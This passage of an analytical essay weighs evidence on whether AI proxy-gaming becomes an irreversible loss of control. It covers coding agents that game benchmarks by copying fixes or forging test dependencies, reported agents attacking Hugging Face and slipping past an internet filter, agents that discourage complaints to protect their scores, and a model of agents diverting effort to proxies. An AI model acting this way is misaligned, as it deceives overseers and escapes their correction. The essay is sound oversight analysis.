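| Gaming | Project history supplied with the tasks contained the fixes | The same leak, and models that used it |

The figures for faulty tests don't show whether the replacement was better. OpenAI audited only the Verified problems that one of its models often failed. The faulty ones it found make up about 16% of the full set of 500. Both benchmarks took their tests from real software projects, so it is not surprising that the replacement had the same fault.

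The gaming also came back. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) notes that files supplied with the tasks, first in SWE-bench and then in Pro, revealed later versions of the code, including the fix. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks models, had already dropped Pro in mid-June because some models copied solutions this way. One leading model also copied published solutions from the internet word for word on 351 tasks that it "solved", and only 237 of those successes held up once the researchers blocked GitHub.

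Blocking internet access led to new exploits. When they could no longer download a fix, some agents altered the stored software that the tests relied on, or supplied a forged version of it. These exploits were harder to see than the copying because neither appeared in the submitted code. Dan and colleagues responded by moving each submission to a clean copy of the project before testing it. They also examine records of what the agents did, because testing in a clean copy can't catch every forgery.

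The repair took a manageable amount of work. The team changed or removed 480 of the 731 tasks, and 23 engineers spent a total of 404 hours checking the suspected faults, or about ten working weeks for one person. That total excludes the automated audits and the project team's own time. AI agents made the work easier by doing much of the initial searching, as they did in OpenAI's audit. But by the time the repair was finished, the best system was solving 99.4% of the tasks, so the repaired benchmark no longer reveals much difference between the leading models, except on a harder subset of 51 tasks.

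OpenAI had an interest in dropping Pro because one of its models scored 31 points on it in Artificial Analysis's index, compared with 64 to 84 on the other tests. But the faults were not just OpenAI's excuse, since Artificial Analysis acted first and most of the V2 team works at Scale AI, which released Pro.

A repair also has to reach everyone who uses the metric. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) says that all four agent benchmarks it reported for the Laguna coding models were open to copying. The developers patched their own versions and offered the fixes to the maintainers, but anyone still using an unpatched version could get inflated scores.

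This looks like ordinary gaming that recurs often. Evaluators noticed each problem and could easily abandon a benchmark because others were available, as Artificial Analysis did when it switched to a different test. An insurer would find it harder to replace its claims department.

### Signs of Clarke's five mechanisms

Clarke's five mechanisms are reasons people might fail to repair a system even after they notice it is pursuing the wrong thing. The first three mostly delay a repair, while dependency and opposition could make the failure permanent. Each should leave evidence an outsider could look for, but that evidence also has a more innocent explanation.

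| Mechanism | Observable sign | Confounder |
|---|---|---|
| Short-term incentives | Managers reject a repair they agree is needed, but would accept it if rivals had to make it too | The repair is poor value, and rivals are a convenient excuse |
| Regulatory capture | Companies that profit from the metric lobby against a specific correction, and regulators drop it | The proposed rule was badly designed |
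| Ambiguity | Well-informed people disagree more about whether there is a problem as the metric improves | The system really is better than what it replaced |
| Dependency | Drills go worse each year, and fewer people have the skills to take over | The workload grew, or the old skills became useless for good reasons |
| Opposition | The system makes complaints, audits or shutdown less likely when this raises its score | The operator told it to, or the effect is accidental |

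Lobbying is the easiest of these to observe and perhaps the hardest to interpret. Clarke's example is Facebook, which spent $17 million lobbying the US government in 2019 while regulators considered new rules on data and misinformation. Large companies lobby on almost everything, so we can learn little from their total spending. It would be more useful to record who opposed individual corrections, such as a rule requiring blind follow-up of insurance claims, and what happened next.

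Dependency can build up even if nobody resists a repair. Clarke compares it to electricity. If researchers showed that using electricity would eventually make the future worse, people would look for ways to modify the grid, and others would try to discredit the research, but hardly anyone would switch off the power. Clarke also expects that if AI replaced most doctors and lawyers, society would close most medical and law schools to save money. The number of people in training would then fall years before a drill in a hospital or law firm went badly, which makes it an early sign of dependency.

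A system can oppose correction without planning its own survival. In one of Clarke's examples, an AI police service that tries to minimize complaints before the end of the day offers better protection to people who don't file any. The insurer could test for similar behavior by giving copies of its agent identical cases and changing only whether an appeal would lower the agent's score. If the agent discourages appeals only when they would lower its score, an accident or a general instruction from managers would be poor explanations for the difference.

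Clarke supports the mechanisms with three historical precedents. Short-term incentives, lobbying and ambiguity delayed action on climate change. Farming spread even though it arguably made people less healthy, because farming communities outnumbered their neighbours and later lost the skills to live by hunting and gathering. The closest precedent is the colonization of New Zealand, where trade made Māori better off at first, but tribes that didn't trade land for guns risked destruction by tribes that did. By 1872 the British had gained much of the control over the country's future and had turned to confiscation and war to keep it.

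Rohin Shah found the New Zealand case a surprisingly good fit and considered dependency and opposition the main reasons to expect lock-in. The precedent is weaker because British settlers had long-term aims of their own, which makes them more like the influence-seeking systems in Part II of Christiano's essay than like a claims agent trained to close tickets. Clarke also chose cases in which people lost control, and recommends looking for others in which the mechanisms were present but people recovered. The phase-out of ozone-depleting chemicals would be a good candidate, since companies and governments had short-term reasons to delay it.

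Shah argued that AI systems are easier to inspect than the people they replace, which is a reason to expect repairs to become cheaper. The insurer can run its agent on the same claim a thousand times, changing one fact each time, which it could never do with a claims handler. Clarke still worried that institutions made up of AI systems might not need junior staff who learn the job and gradually earn trust, so competition could push them towards structures that people find hard to follow. Shah replied that organizations would still need to divide work into separate parts, which should keep them about as understandable as today's, though he called this "not a particularly strong argument". A company could check by measuring how long its auditors take to trace bad decisions to their causes, and comparing decisions that passed through staff with those that passed through several agents.

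### Pinter's model of market discipline

Clarke's first mechanism treats competition as a reason why repairs don't happen. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, shows that market prices can also restrain an agent that pursues a proxy. Gabor Pinter is an economist at the Bank for International Settlements. In his model, each firm has a fixed amount of AI capacity, A. Its agent puts an amount a into useful work and diverts the rest, b, to raising a proxy score, for example by passing performance evaluations without delivering the software that the firm needs. The owner knows what the agent values but can't control how it divides its time. The agent chooses the split that maximizes

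m × Π(a) + f(b)

where Π(a) is the firm's profit and f(b) is the agent's proxy score. The remaining term, m, is the fraction of profit that owners can expect to keep after allowing for the risk of a disaster that hits every firm. If the agent diverts anything at all, it goes on diverting until

m × Πₐ = ψ ÷ (b₀ + b)

The left side is the expected profit the firm loses when the agent diverts one more unit of capacity. Πₐ is the extra profit from one more unit of useful work. The right side is what the diverted unit adds to the proxy score. The constant ψ measures how much the agent values the proxy, and b₀ controls how quickly extra diversion stops being worthwhile.

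Suppose agents everywhere divert more. Firms then have less useful AI work to combine with labour, so they want fewer workers, and wages fall. Cheaper labour makes each remaining unit of useful AI work more profitable, so Πₐ rises even though total profits fall. The rise in Πₐ gives agents a reason to divert less, which Pinter calls price discipline.

Shared risk works in the opposite direction. Diversion at one firm can harm others, as the attack on Hugging Face did. As total diversion rises, a common disaster becomes more likely and m falls. A disaster reduces profits but not the agent's proxy score, which makes useful work less attractive. If a disaster reduced both equally, this feedback would disappear.

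When the feedback is strong, the same economy can settle at very different levels of diversion. The levels in the first row below come from Pinter's example, and we calculated the rest from his equations.

| | Low diversion | Middle | High diversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity diverted | 3% | 35% | 87% |
| Chance of a common disaster | 14% | 83% | 99% |
| Fraction of profit owners expect to keep (m) | 0.86 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
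| Extra profit from one more unit of useful work (Πₐ) | 0.20 | 0.28 | 1.02 |
| m × Πₐ, which equals the gain in proxy score | 0.18 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

From the low case to the high case, useful work becomes about five times as valuable at the margin, so price discipline is strong. But the fraction of profit that owners expect to keep falls nearly fortyfold, which outweighs this effect. The middle case is unstable. If agents expect slightly more diversion than 35%, their choices produce even more, and if they expect slightly less, diversion falls towards 3%.

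In the example, ψ starts at 0.023. If it rises by about 18%, the low-diversion outcome is no longer possible. Returning ψ to 0.023 makes that outcome possible again, but the high-diversion outcome also remains possible until ψ falls about 27% below its original value. A correction that only reversed the rise might therefore fail. This is our inference, not Pinter's, and his model doesn't describe how an economy would move from one outcome to another. The example is also extreme, because the disaster destroys 99% of output.

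In the model, an owner who installs less AI alone bears the whole loss of income, while the lower risk benefits everyone. With one industry, a small cut in AI capacity by all firms together leaves people better off, provided the risk feedback isn't too strong. With two industries, the result can reverse, because expanding AI in one can draw agents in the other back to useful work. Paying for more checks on agents doesn't always help, because more useful work raises wages, which weakens price discipline. Moving a little money from AI capacity to checking does help in the one-industry model when common risk responds to diversion.

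Robin Hanson asked in 2019 for a concrete model in which delegating to agents leads to huge losses, and Pinter's high-diversion outcome partly provides one. But the losses come mainly from the assumed disaster, not from agents being smarter than their employers. The model also treats profit as the owner's true goal, whereas Christiano treats it as one of the proxies. So an insurance agent that raises profit by underpaying customers isn't diverting anything in Pinter's sense, and price discipline wouldn't stop it.

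Pinter had no data on how much capacity real agents divert, so he asked four language models for plausible values, three times each. Their central answers gave diversion of 1% to 7% of capacity and a 0.1% to 1.3% chance of a common disaster over a year, with no second outcome in which diversion was high. These figures are reassuring only if the models' guesses are good. Most of them directly estimated how much agents would divert without any shared risk, so low diversion was largely an assumption, and the equations added at most 0.13 percentage points to it.

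The less optimistic answers were very different. Two of the 36 scenarios the models supplied implied disaster probabilities of about 68% and 83%, and Pinter could construct a case with three possible outcomes from values within one model's stated ranges. He also couldn't verify which model versions had answered. The twelve answers are far from independent because they came from four models with similar training data. Pinter presents the exercise as exploratory. Measuring diversion with random audits would be a better start.

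### Companies that pulled back

A firm can reverse a decision to automate, as the Swedish payments company Klarna did. In early 2024, Klarna announced that its AI assistant was handling two-thirds of its customer service chats, the work of about 700 people. In May 2025, its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given too much weight to cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a human.

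This is what we would expect from ordinary gaming where bad service drives customers away. But Klarna only partly withdrew, since the assistant kept much of the work, and it isn't clear that anyone had trained the assistant on measured results. Klarna could also recruit easily because other companies still employed people who knew how to do the job. If the whole industry had automated ten years earlier, the same decision would have been much harder to carry out. One company's difficulty in withdrawing therefore understates dependency while its competitors still employ people with the skills.

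OpenAI made more expensive corrections in 2026. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, for two weeks it paused the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. On 20 September, an agent in training got past an internet filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that the company then announced a much broader pause covering its most capable models. OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests, according to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests,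 WSJ reports* (2026).

These decisions count against the strong claim that competition already makes such corrections impossible. OpenAI gave up training time and a product launch while its rivals were still releasing models. However, an agent escaped its limits again about ten weeks after the attack. This would count as a recurrence under the insurer's 12-month rule if the two incidents are treated as the same problem, which is debatable because the July agents were trying to trick a scorer and the September agent's aim is less clear. Break-ins also attract investigators and lawsuits, so pausing may have been less harmful to the company than continuing. A model that served its users badly without anyone noticing would not create the same pressure.

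Anthropic's policy change in February 2026 points the other way. Its revised Responsible Scaling Policy dropped a promise to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This closely matches the table's sign of short-term incentives, because Anthropic's willingness to pause now depends on what its rivals do.

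A change in a written promise is weaker evidence than a refusal to make a needed repair. The old promise may never have been credible, and a company that expects to break a rule under pressure may be more honest if it rewrites the rule first. Anthropic also stopped some work after dropping its promise. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), it disclosed that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to coordinate on the pace of development, which would make slowing down less of a disadvantage for any one company. But we can't tell from pauses of a few weeks whether Anthropic or OpenAI would hold back for a year while a competitor moved ahead, the situation for which Anthropic has withdrawn its promise.

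## Weighing the signs together

OpenAI paused training after its agents attacked Hugging Face, while Anthropic dropped a promise to pause. People could cite either decision as evidence about whether competition prevents repair, and the signs in an insurer's records can conflict in the same way. An analyst who wants a single answer has to decide how much weight to give each sign and then combine them. An analyst who chooses the right weights can still easily combine the signs incorrectly.

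### Bayes' rule in odds form

The usual method is Bayes' rule, which D'Agostini (2010), in *A defense of Columbo*, explains with two types of box. One type contains only white balls, and the other contains one white ball and twelve black ones. Someone picks a box at random, draws a ball and gets white. A white ball is certain from an all-white box and has a 1 in 13 chance from a mixed one, so the likelihood ratio is 13. The rule says

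new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

If the two types of box were equally common, drawing the white ball makes the odds 13 to 1 that the box is all white, a probability of about 93%. If mixed boxes were 13 times as common as all-white ones, the same draw only makes the odds even.

A common mistake is to read the probability backwards. The 1 in 13 is the chance of drawing white from a mixed box, which is different from the chance that the box is mixed. Similarly, if 60% of companies that are losing control of their AI show a certain symptom, there isn't necessarily a 60% chance that a company with that symptom is losing control.

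### The insurer's bad year

Suppose the insurer's analyst starts with odds of 1 to 4, or a 20% probability, on proxy displacement, meaning that the company is heading for a point where it can no longer make its agent serve customers. The alternative is ordinary gaming. These odds and the other inputs to the example are invented. Over the next year, she sees three signs and estimates how many insurers would show each one under each explanation.

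| Sign | If heading for displacement | If ordinary gaming | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegation keeps rising after a known failure | 90% | 75% | 1.2 |
| The carry-over ratio keeps falling after the insurer revises the metric | 60% | 30% | 2 |
| Correction times lengthen | 45% | 15% | 3 |

If she treats the signs as independent, she can multiply the ratios:

1/4 × 1.2 × 2 × 3 = 1.8

Odds of 1.8 to 1 correspond to a probability of 1.8 ÷ 2.8, or about 64%. Three signs, none of them very strong, seem to have made an initially unlikely explanation more likely than not.

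### Signs that share causes

The multiplication is valid only if the signs are independent within each explanation. *Conditional independence as a statistical assessment of evidence integration processes* (Salinas and Stanford, 2024) gives the example of Carol, who is more likely to be at home after 6 pm, and her dog, which barks more when she is out. At first, there is a 40% chance that she is at home. Learning either that it is after six or that the dog is quiet raises this to 60%, and learning both raises it to 77%. Multiplying works here because the dog's barking depends only on whether Carol is home, whatever the time. If the dog also fell asleep at six every evening, its silence would be weaker evidence and 77% would be too high.

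The insurer's last two signs fail this condition. A bad storm season could lower the carry-over ratio by making claims harder to settle, and lengthen corrections by leaving staff too busy to look into complaints. The definitions also link the two signs, because a correction counts as complete only when the independent measure recovers. Anything that keeps the follow-up results low, including a fault in the follow-up itself, will therefore delay the recorded correction. Both signs can appear together at an insurer with nothing worse than ordinary gaming.

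The analyst should instead ask how common longer corrections are among insurers whose carry-over ratio is already falling. Suppose 52.5% of those heading for displacement have longer corrections, compared with 30% of those with ordinary gaming. Longer corrections then multiply the odds of displacement by 52.5/30 = 1.75, and the last two signs together multiply them by 2 × 1.75 = 3.5, rather than the 6 she had assumed. The odds become 1/4 × 1.2 × 3.5 = 1.05, a probability of about 51%.

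The same calculation for 10,000 imaginary insurers makes the error easier to see.

| Insurers remaining after each sign | Heading for displacement | Ordinary gaming |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| Delegation keeps rising | 1,800 | 6,000 |
| The carry-over ratio also falls | 1,080 | 1,800 |
| Corrections also lengthen, if independent | 486 | 270 |
| Corrections also lengthen, with shared causes | 567 | 540 |

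Allowing for shared causes adds 81 companies to the first column and 270 to the second, so most of the insurers the first calculation left out were ordinary ones having a bad year.

Medical tests provide a real example. *Defining the True Sensitivity of Culture for the Diagnosis of Melioidosis* examined five tests for a bacterial infection. If the tests had been independent given a patient's true condition, about 49 patients should have tested positive on all five, but 69 did. *Evaluation of tuberculosis diagnostic test accuracy using Bayesian latent class analysis* accounts for this dependence by estimating each test's result given the results of earlier tests, as the insurer's analyst did with correction times.

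The error can grow quickly as people add more signs. D'Agostini shows that many weak and uncertain clues can together support a firm conclusion. Ten independent clues that each multiply the odds by 3 would together multiply them by about 59,000. But ten news stories about flattering chatbots may all have the same cause, such as training on users' approval, in which case they are worth little more than one story. The insurer's delegation figures may also overlap with its other signs, since an agent that makes more decisions has more chances to find exploits.

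### A better year

Suppose instead that delegation still rose that year (1.2), but the gap closed after the insurer revised its metric (0.5) and corrections sped up (1/3). The odds would be 1/4 × 1.2 × 0.5 × 1/3 = 0.05, so the probability would fall to about 5%.

The two improvements could also share a cause, such as a season without storms. If together they multiplied the odds by 1/3.5 instead of 1/6, the probability would be about 8%.

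### How much depends on judgement

The analyst didn't measure any of these ratios or the odds she started with. The table shows how her result changes with the starting probability.

| Starting probability | Bad year, signs treated as independent | Bad year, with shared causes | Better year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 27% | 18% | 1% |
| 20% | 64% | 51% | 5% |
| 50% | 88% | 81% | 17% |

Two people who agree about the evidence from the bad year could still end up at 18% and 81% because they started from different odds. The analyst's ratios are therefore more useful to publish than her final probability, since readers can apply them to their own starting odds. She should also publish a range. If the combined ratio for the last two signs in the bad year could be anywhere from 2 to 5, a 20% starting probability leads to a result between 38% and 60%.

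D'Agostini recommends using imaginary bets to turn a vague opinion into a number. The analyst could ask herself whether she would rather bet that corrections will take longer this year at an insurer with ordinary gaming, or that a ball drawn from a box with 15 white balls in 100 will be white. If she prefers the first bet, her 15% estimate is too low. Records of how long the company's staff took to correct each other would be an even better basis for the estimate.

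Real signs are harder to judge than invented ones. *Who's in Charge?* found that disempowerment potential became more common over time in conversations where users left feedback, but its researchers are unsure what drove the increase. People may have started bringing more personal problems to AI, or different people may have started leaving feedback. Until someone rules out these explanations, it would be hard to justify a ratio much above 1 for this sign.

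The percentages also assume that either displacement or ordinary gaming explains the insurer's bad year. If a software fault could also have caused it, 51% is too high. Both explanations would become less probable, but the odds between them would stay the same.

### Reading the combined patterns

An institution without good estimates can still use the pattern of signs to decide what to do next.

| Delegation | Gap after people revise the metric | Corrections | What the pattern suggests | Next step |
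|---|---|---|---|---|
| High and rising | Reopens wider each time | Slower, and repairs often fail | Supports the gradual-failure story | Give the agent no new powers and run a withdrawal drill |
| High | Closes | Fast and lasting | Weakens the story | Continue, and keep auditing |
| Low | Wide | Fast or slow | Ordinary gaming, mostly by people | Change the metric or the rewards attached to it |
| High | Closes | Fast, but new exploits keep appearing | Fits both explanations | Check whether later exploits are harder to find |
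| High | Stays wide | Fast to notice, slow to repair | Bad incentives, which fit both explanations | Ask whether managers would accept the repair if rivals had to make it too |
| High | No gap visible | No known exploits | Very little | Plant errors and audit random cases |
| Flat, with no rise in optimization pressure | Any | Any | No test of either explanation | Repeat the measurements when one of them rises |

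The US veterans' hospitals with the false waiting times belong in the third row, because no AI was making the decisions.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that permanent disempowerment requires people to lose both their influence over important decisions and any realistic means of regaining it. By that standard, high delegation alone is not enough. Fast, lasting repairs are evidence that people still have the means to regain influence, especially if some were expensive.

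### From one insurer to a society

The 51% and the 5% apply to the insurer, not to the society around it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that each decision to delegate can be reasonable while the combined effect weakens the institutions through which people challenge decisions and change objectives. The insurer relies on courts, regulators and a supply of trained staff, but no one can tell from its own figures whether other companies' choices are weakening them. An insurer could also lose control of its claims agent without society losing control, since it might go bankrupt while its customers moved to a better insurer.

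Suppose results like those of the better year would appear at 60% of firms in a society with only ordinary gaming, and at 45% in a society on Christiano's path. Finding one such firm gives a likelihood ratio of 0.75, which lowers a 20% probability for the society to about 16%. The same results lowered the probability for the insurer itself to 5%. Ten such firms would be stronger evidence about the society, but the gain would be much smaller if they all used the same vendor's model or had volunteered for the study because they were good at repairs.

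Results may not carry over between countries either. Jedlička suggests that the European Union's emphasis on workers' rights and social security may help it absorb the shocks of AI better than other places, so a study of European insurers could make the rest of the world look safer than it is. To support conclusions about society, a sample would need to cover several countries and vendors. It should also include police forces and benefits offices, whose users can't switch to another provider.

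### How people could game the signs

Once the signs of proxy displacement affect what happens to the insurer, its managers have a reason to improve the figures. *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (Campbell, 1976) describes this problem, now known as Campbell's law: the more people use a number to make social decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the process it is meant to monitor.

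Suppose a regulator lets insurers give their agents more authority only if the signs look healthy. A manager could lower the effective delegation share by telling reviewers which week the planted errors will arrive. She could raise the carry-over ratio by giving the follow-up questions to the team that trains the agent, so they can train it on the points callers ask about. Correction time is probably the easiest to game, because an exploit that nobody looks for never gets recorded.

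This kind of gaming makes all the signs look reassuring at once, which limits how much the regulator can conclude from good results. D'Agostini's model distinguishes a ball's color from the color a witness reports, and the regulator similarly sees only what the insurer reports. Suppose one insurer in ten, under either explanation, doctors its figures to look like the better year. The probability of displacement after such a year is then about 11%, compared with 5% without doctoring. It would still be about 8% even if no honest insurer heading for displacement could produce those figures. To lower it much further, the regulator would have to make doctoring less likely.

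Publishing the signs can also change behavior without anyone cheating. Jedlička cites the classic example of a bank that fails because customers believe it will fail and withdraw their money. A published warning about proxy displacement could instead prevent what it predicts by prompting repairs. An analyst who sees corrections speed up after her warning shouldn't assume it was mistaken when she gave it.

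### Rules to set before measuring

The insurer should decide what will count as each sign before it collects the data. It might count the carry-over ratio as falling if the ratio drops in each of the next three retraining rounds, with at least 2,000 customers in every follow-up. It might count corrections as slower if the share of exploits corrected within six months drops by ten percentage points from one year to the next. The insurer should also commit to a response, such as returning claim refusals to staff if both signs appear.

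Nobody knows where the point of no return is, so these thresholds won't mark it. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) lists finding such tipping points as an unsolved research problem, and warns that people may not notice subtle losses of control until they have already ceded authority. That risk is a reason to set the thresholds low and accept some false alarms.

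Time windows involve a similar choice. Christiano thinks the decisive period could be short, so the insurer needs to check for warnings every quarter. But judging whether the gradual-failure story is true takes years of data. The analyst should fix both windows in advance, or she can always find a period that supports what she already believes.

She could also find a region that supports it. Suppose the insurer has ten regional offices and she reports only one where the carry-over ratio fell. If each office independently has a 30% chance of a fall under ordinary gaming, there is a 97% chance that at least one of the ten will show it. Under displacement the chance is almost 100%. Finding one office with a fall gives a likelihood ratio of only about 1.03, while a fall at an office chosen in advance would give 2. The insurer should publish the results from all ten, including those where nothing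 changed, because otherwise companies will tend to release reassuring results and their critics will repeat the alarming ones.

Nobody whose pay depends on closed tickets should choose the follow-up sample, make the calls or decide when a repair is complete. For monitoring on a larger scale, *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) recommends an international body independent of AI developers. Based on interviews with 14 experts, it concludes that steady funding from outside the industry would help more than any other structural change. Some of the evidence it suggests using, such as procurement records, budgets and regulatory filings, is already public, so monitors could collect it without a company's permission. It also reports that people review agents' work less critically as the agents prove useful, so monitors have to study the reviewers as well as the AI. The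 proposals are untested because nobody has yet confirmed a real case of the loss of control they are designed to detect.

Auditors can become too trusting as well. If the insurer replaces them every two or three years and chooses the offices they visit at random, managers will find it harder to learn what the auditors check. But a stricter new team will find more exploits even if there are no more than before. The insurer can adjust for this by having the old and new teams audit the same hundred cases.

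### What would count against the story

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, criticize Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligent AI built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. They call a theory "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes testable predictions only about future superintelligent systems. In their view, developers have made AI much more controllable by releasing models, observing problems and patching them. They aren't criticizing Christiano, and they count sycophancy and reward hacking among the most plausible risks because both already occur. Still, his story is open to similar criticism, because a defender can answer any good result by saying that the trouble hasn't started yet.

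If a sign supports an explanation, its absence has to count against that explanation. The insurer's analyst thought corrections would lengthen at 45% of insurers heading for displacement and 15% of those with ordinary gaming. They would therefore fail to lengthen at 55% and 85%, a ratio of about 0.65. The absence of a rise in delegation would be stronger evidence against displacement. A rise has a ratio of only 1.2, but no rise would have a ratio of 0.4 (10% ÷ 25%), because people are very likely to keep delegating if Christiano's story is right.

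One good year is weak evidence against a story that expects some good years. A sustained pattern would be much stronger. Suppose researchers follow several dozen institutions in different countries for five years, while the share of high-stakes decisions left to outcome-trained agents doubles and developers push the metrics harder. The following results together should count heavily against the gradual-failure story:

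- After each revision of a metric, the carry-over ratio returns to at least its earlier level.
- Institutions correct at least as large a share of exploits within six months as they did at the start, and the backlog doesn't grow.
- Random audits find that later exploits are no harder to detect, and fewer repairs fail.
- Withdrawal drills go no worse than before, and institutions that make expensive repairs don't lose out to rivals that refuse.

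The five years and the doubling are also judgements. A defender who thinks either is too small should propose another figure before the data arrive. Defenders of the ordinary-gaming explanation should likewise set a deadline for repairs.

Even this pattern wouldn't refute the story. In D'Agostini's account, evidence falsifies a hypothesis only if the hypothesis makes that evidence impossible, which gives a likelihood ratio of zero. Under Christiano's story, five good years are unlikely but possible. If the whole pattern had a likelihood ratio of 0.05, a starting probability of 20% would fall to about 1%.

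In his comments on *What failure looks like*, Christiano describes a harder problem, in which AI systems choose actions they predict will lead to videos that people rate as acceptable. He thinks the videos will still look fine when things have gone badly wrong, and that recognizing the problem will require facts too complicated for people to understand. The insurer's follow-up calls might fail in the same way. Healthy signs would then be about as likely under either explanation, and their likelihood ratios would move towards 1.

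But Christiano also expects most ways of corrupting sensors to pass through intermediate stages with hints a weaker AI could recognize, and he thinks this protection would last until quite late. The five-year test is meant to detect trouble during that earlier period. Someone who expects no visible trouble at any stage can dismiss five years without it, but they can't then cite Facebook's ranking or ChatGPT's flattery as evidence, because their version of the story doesn't predict visible failures.
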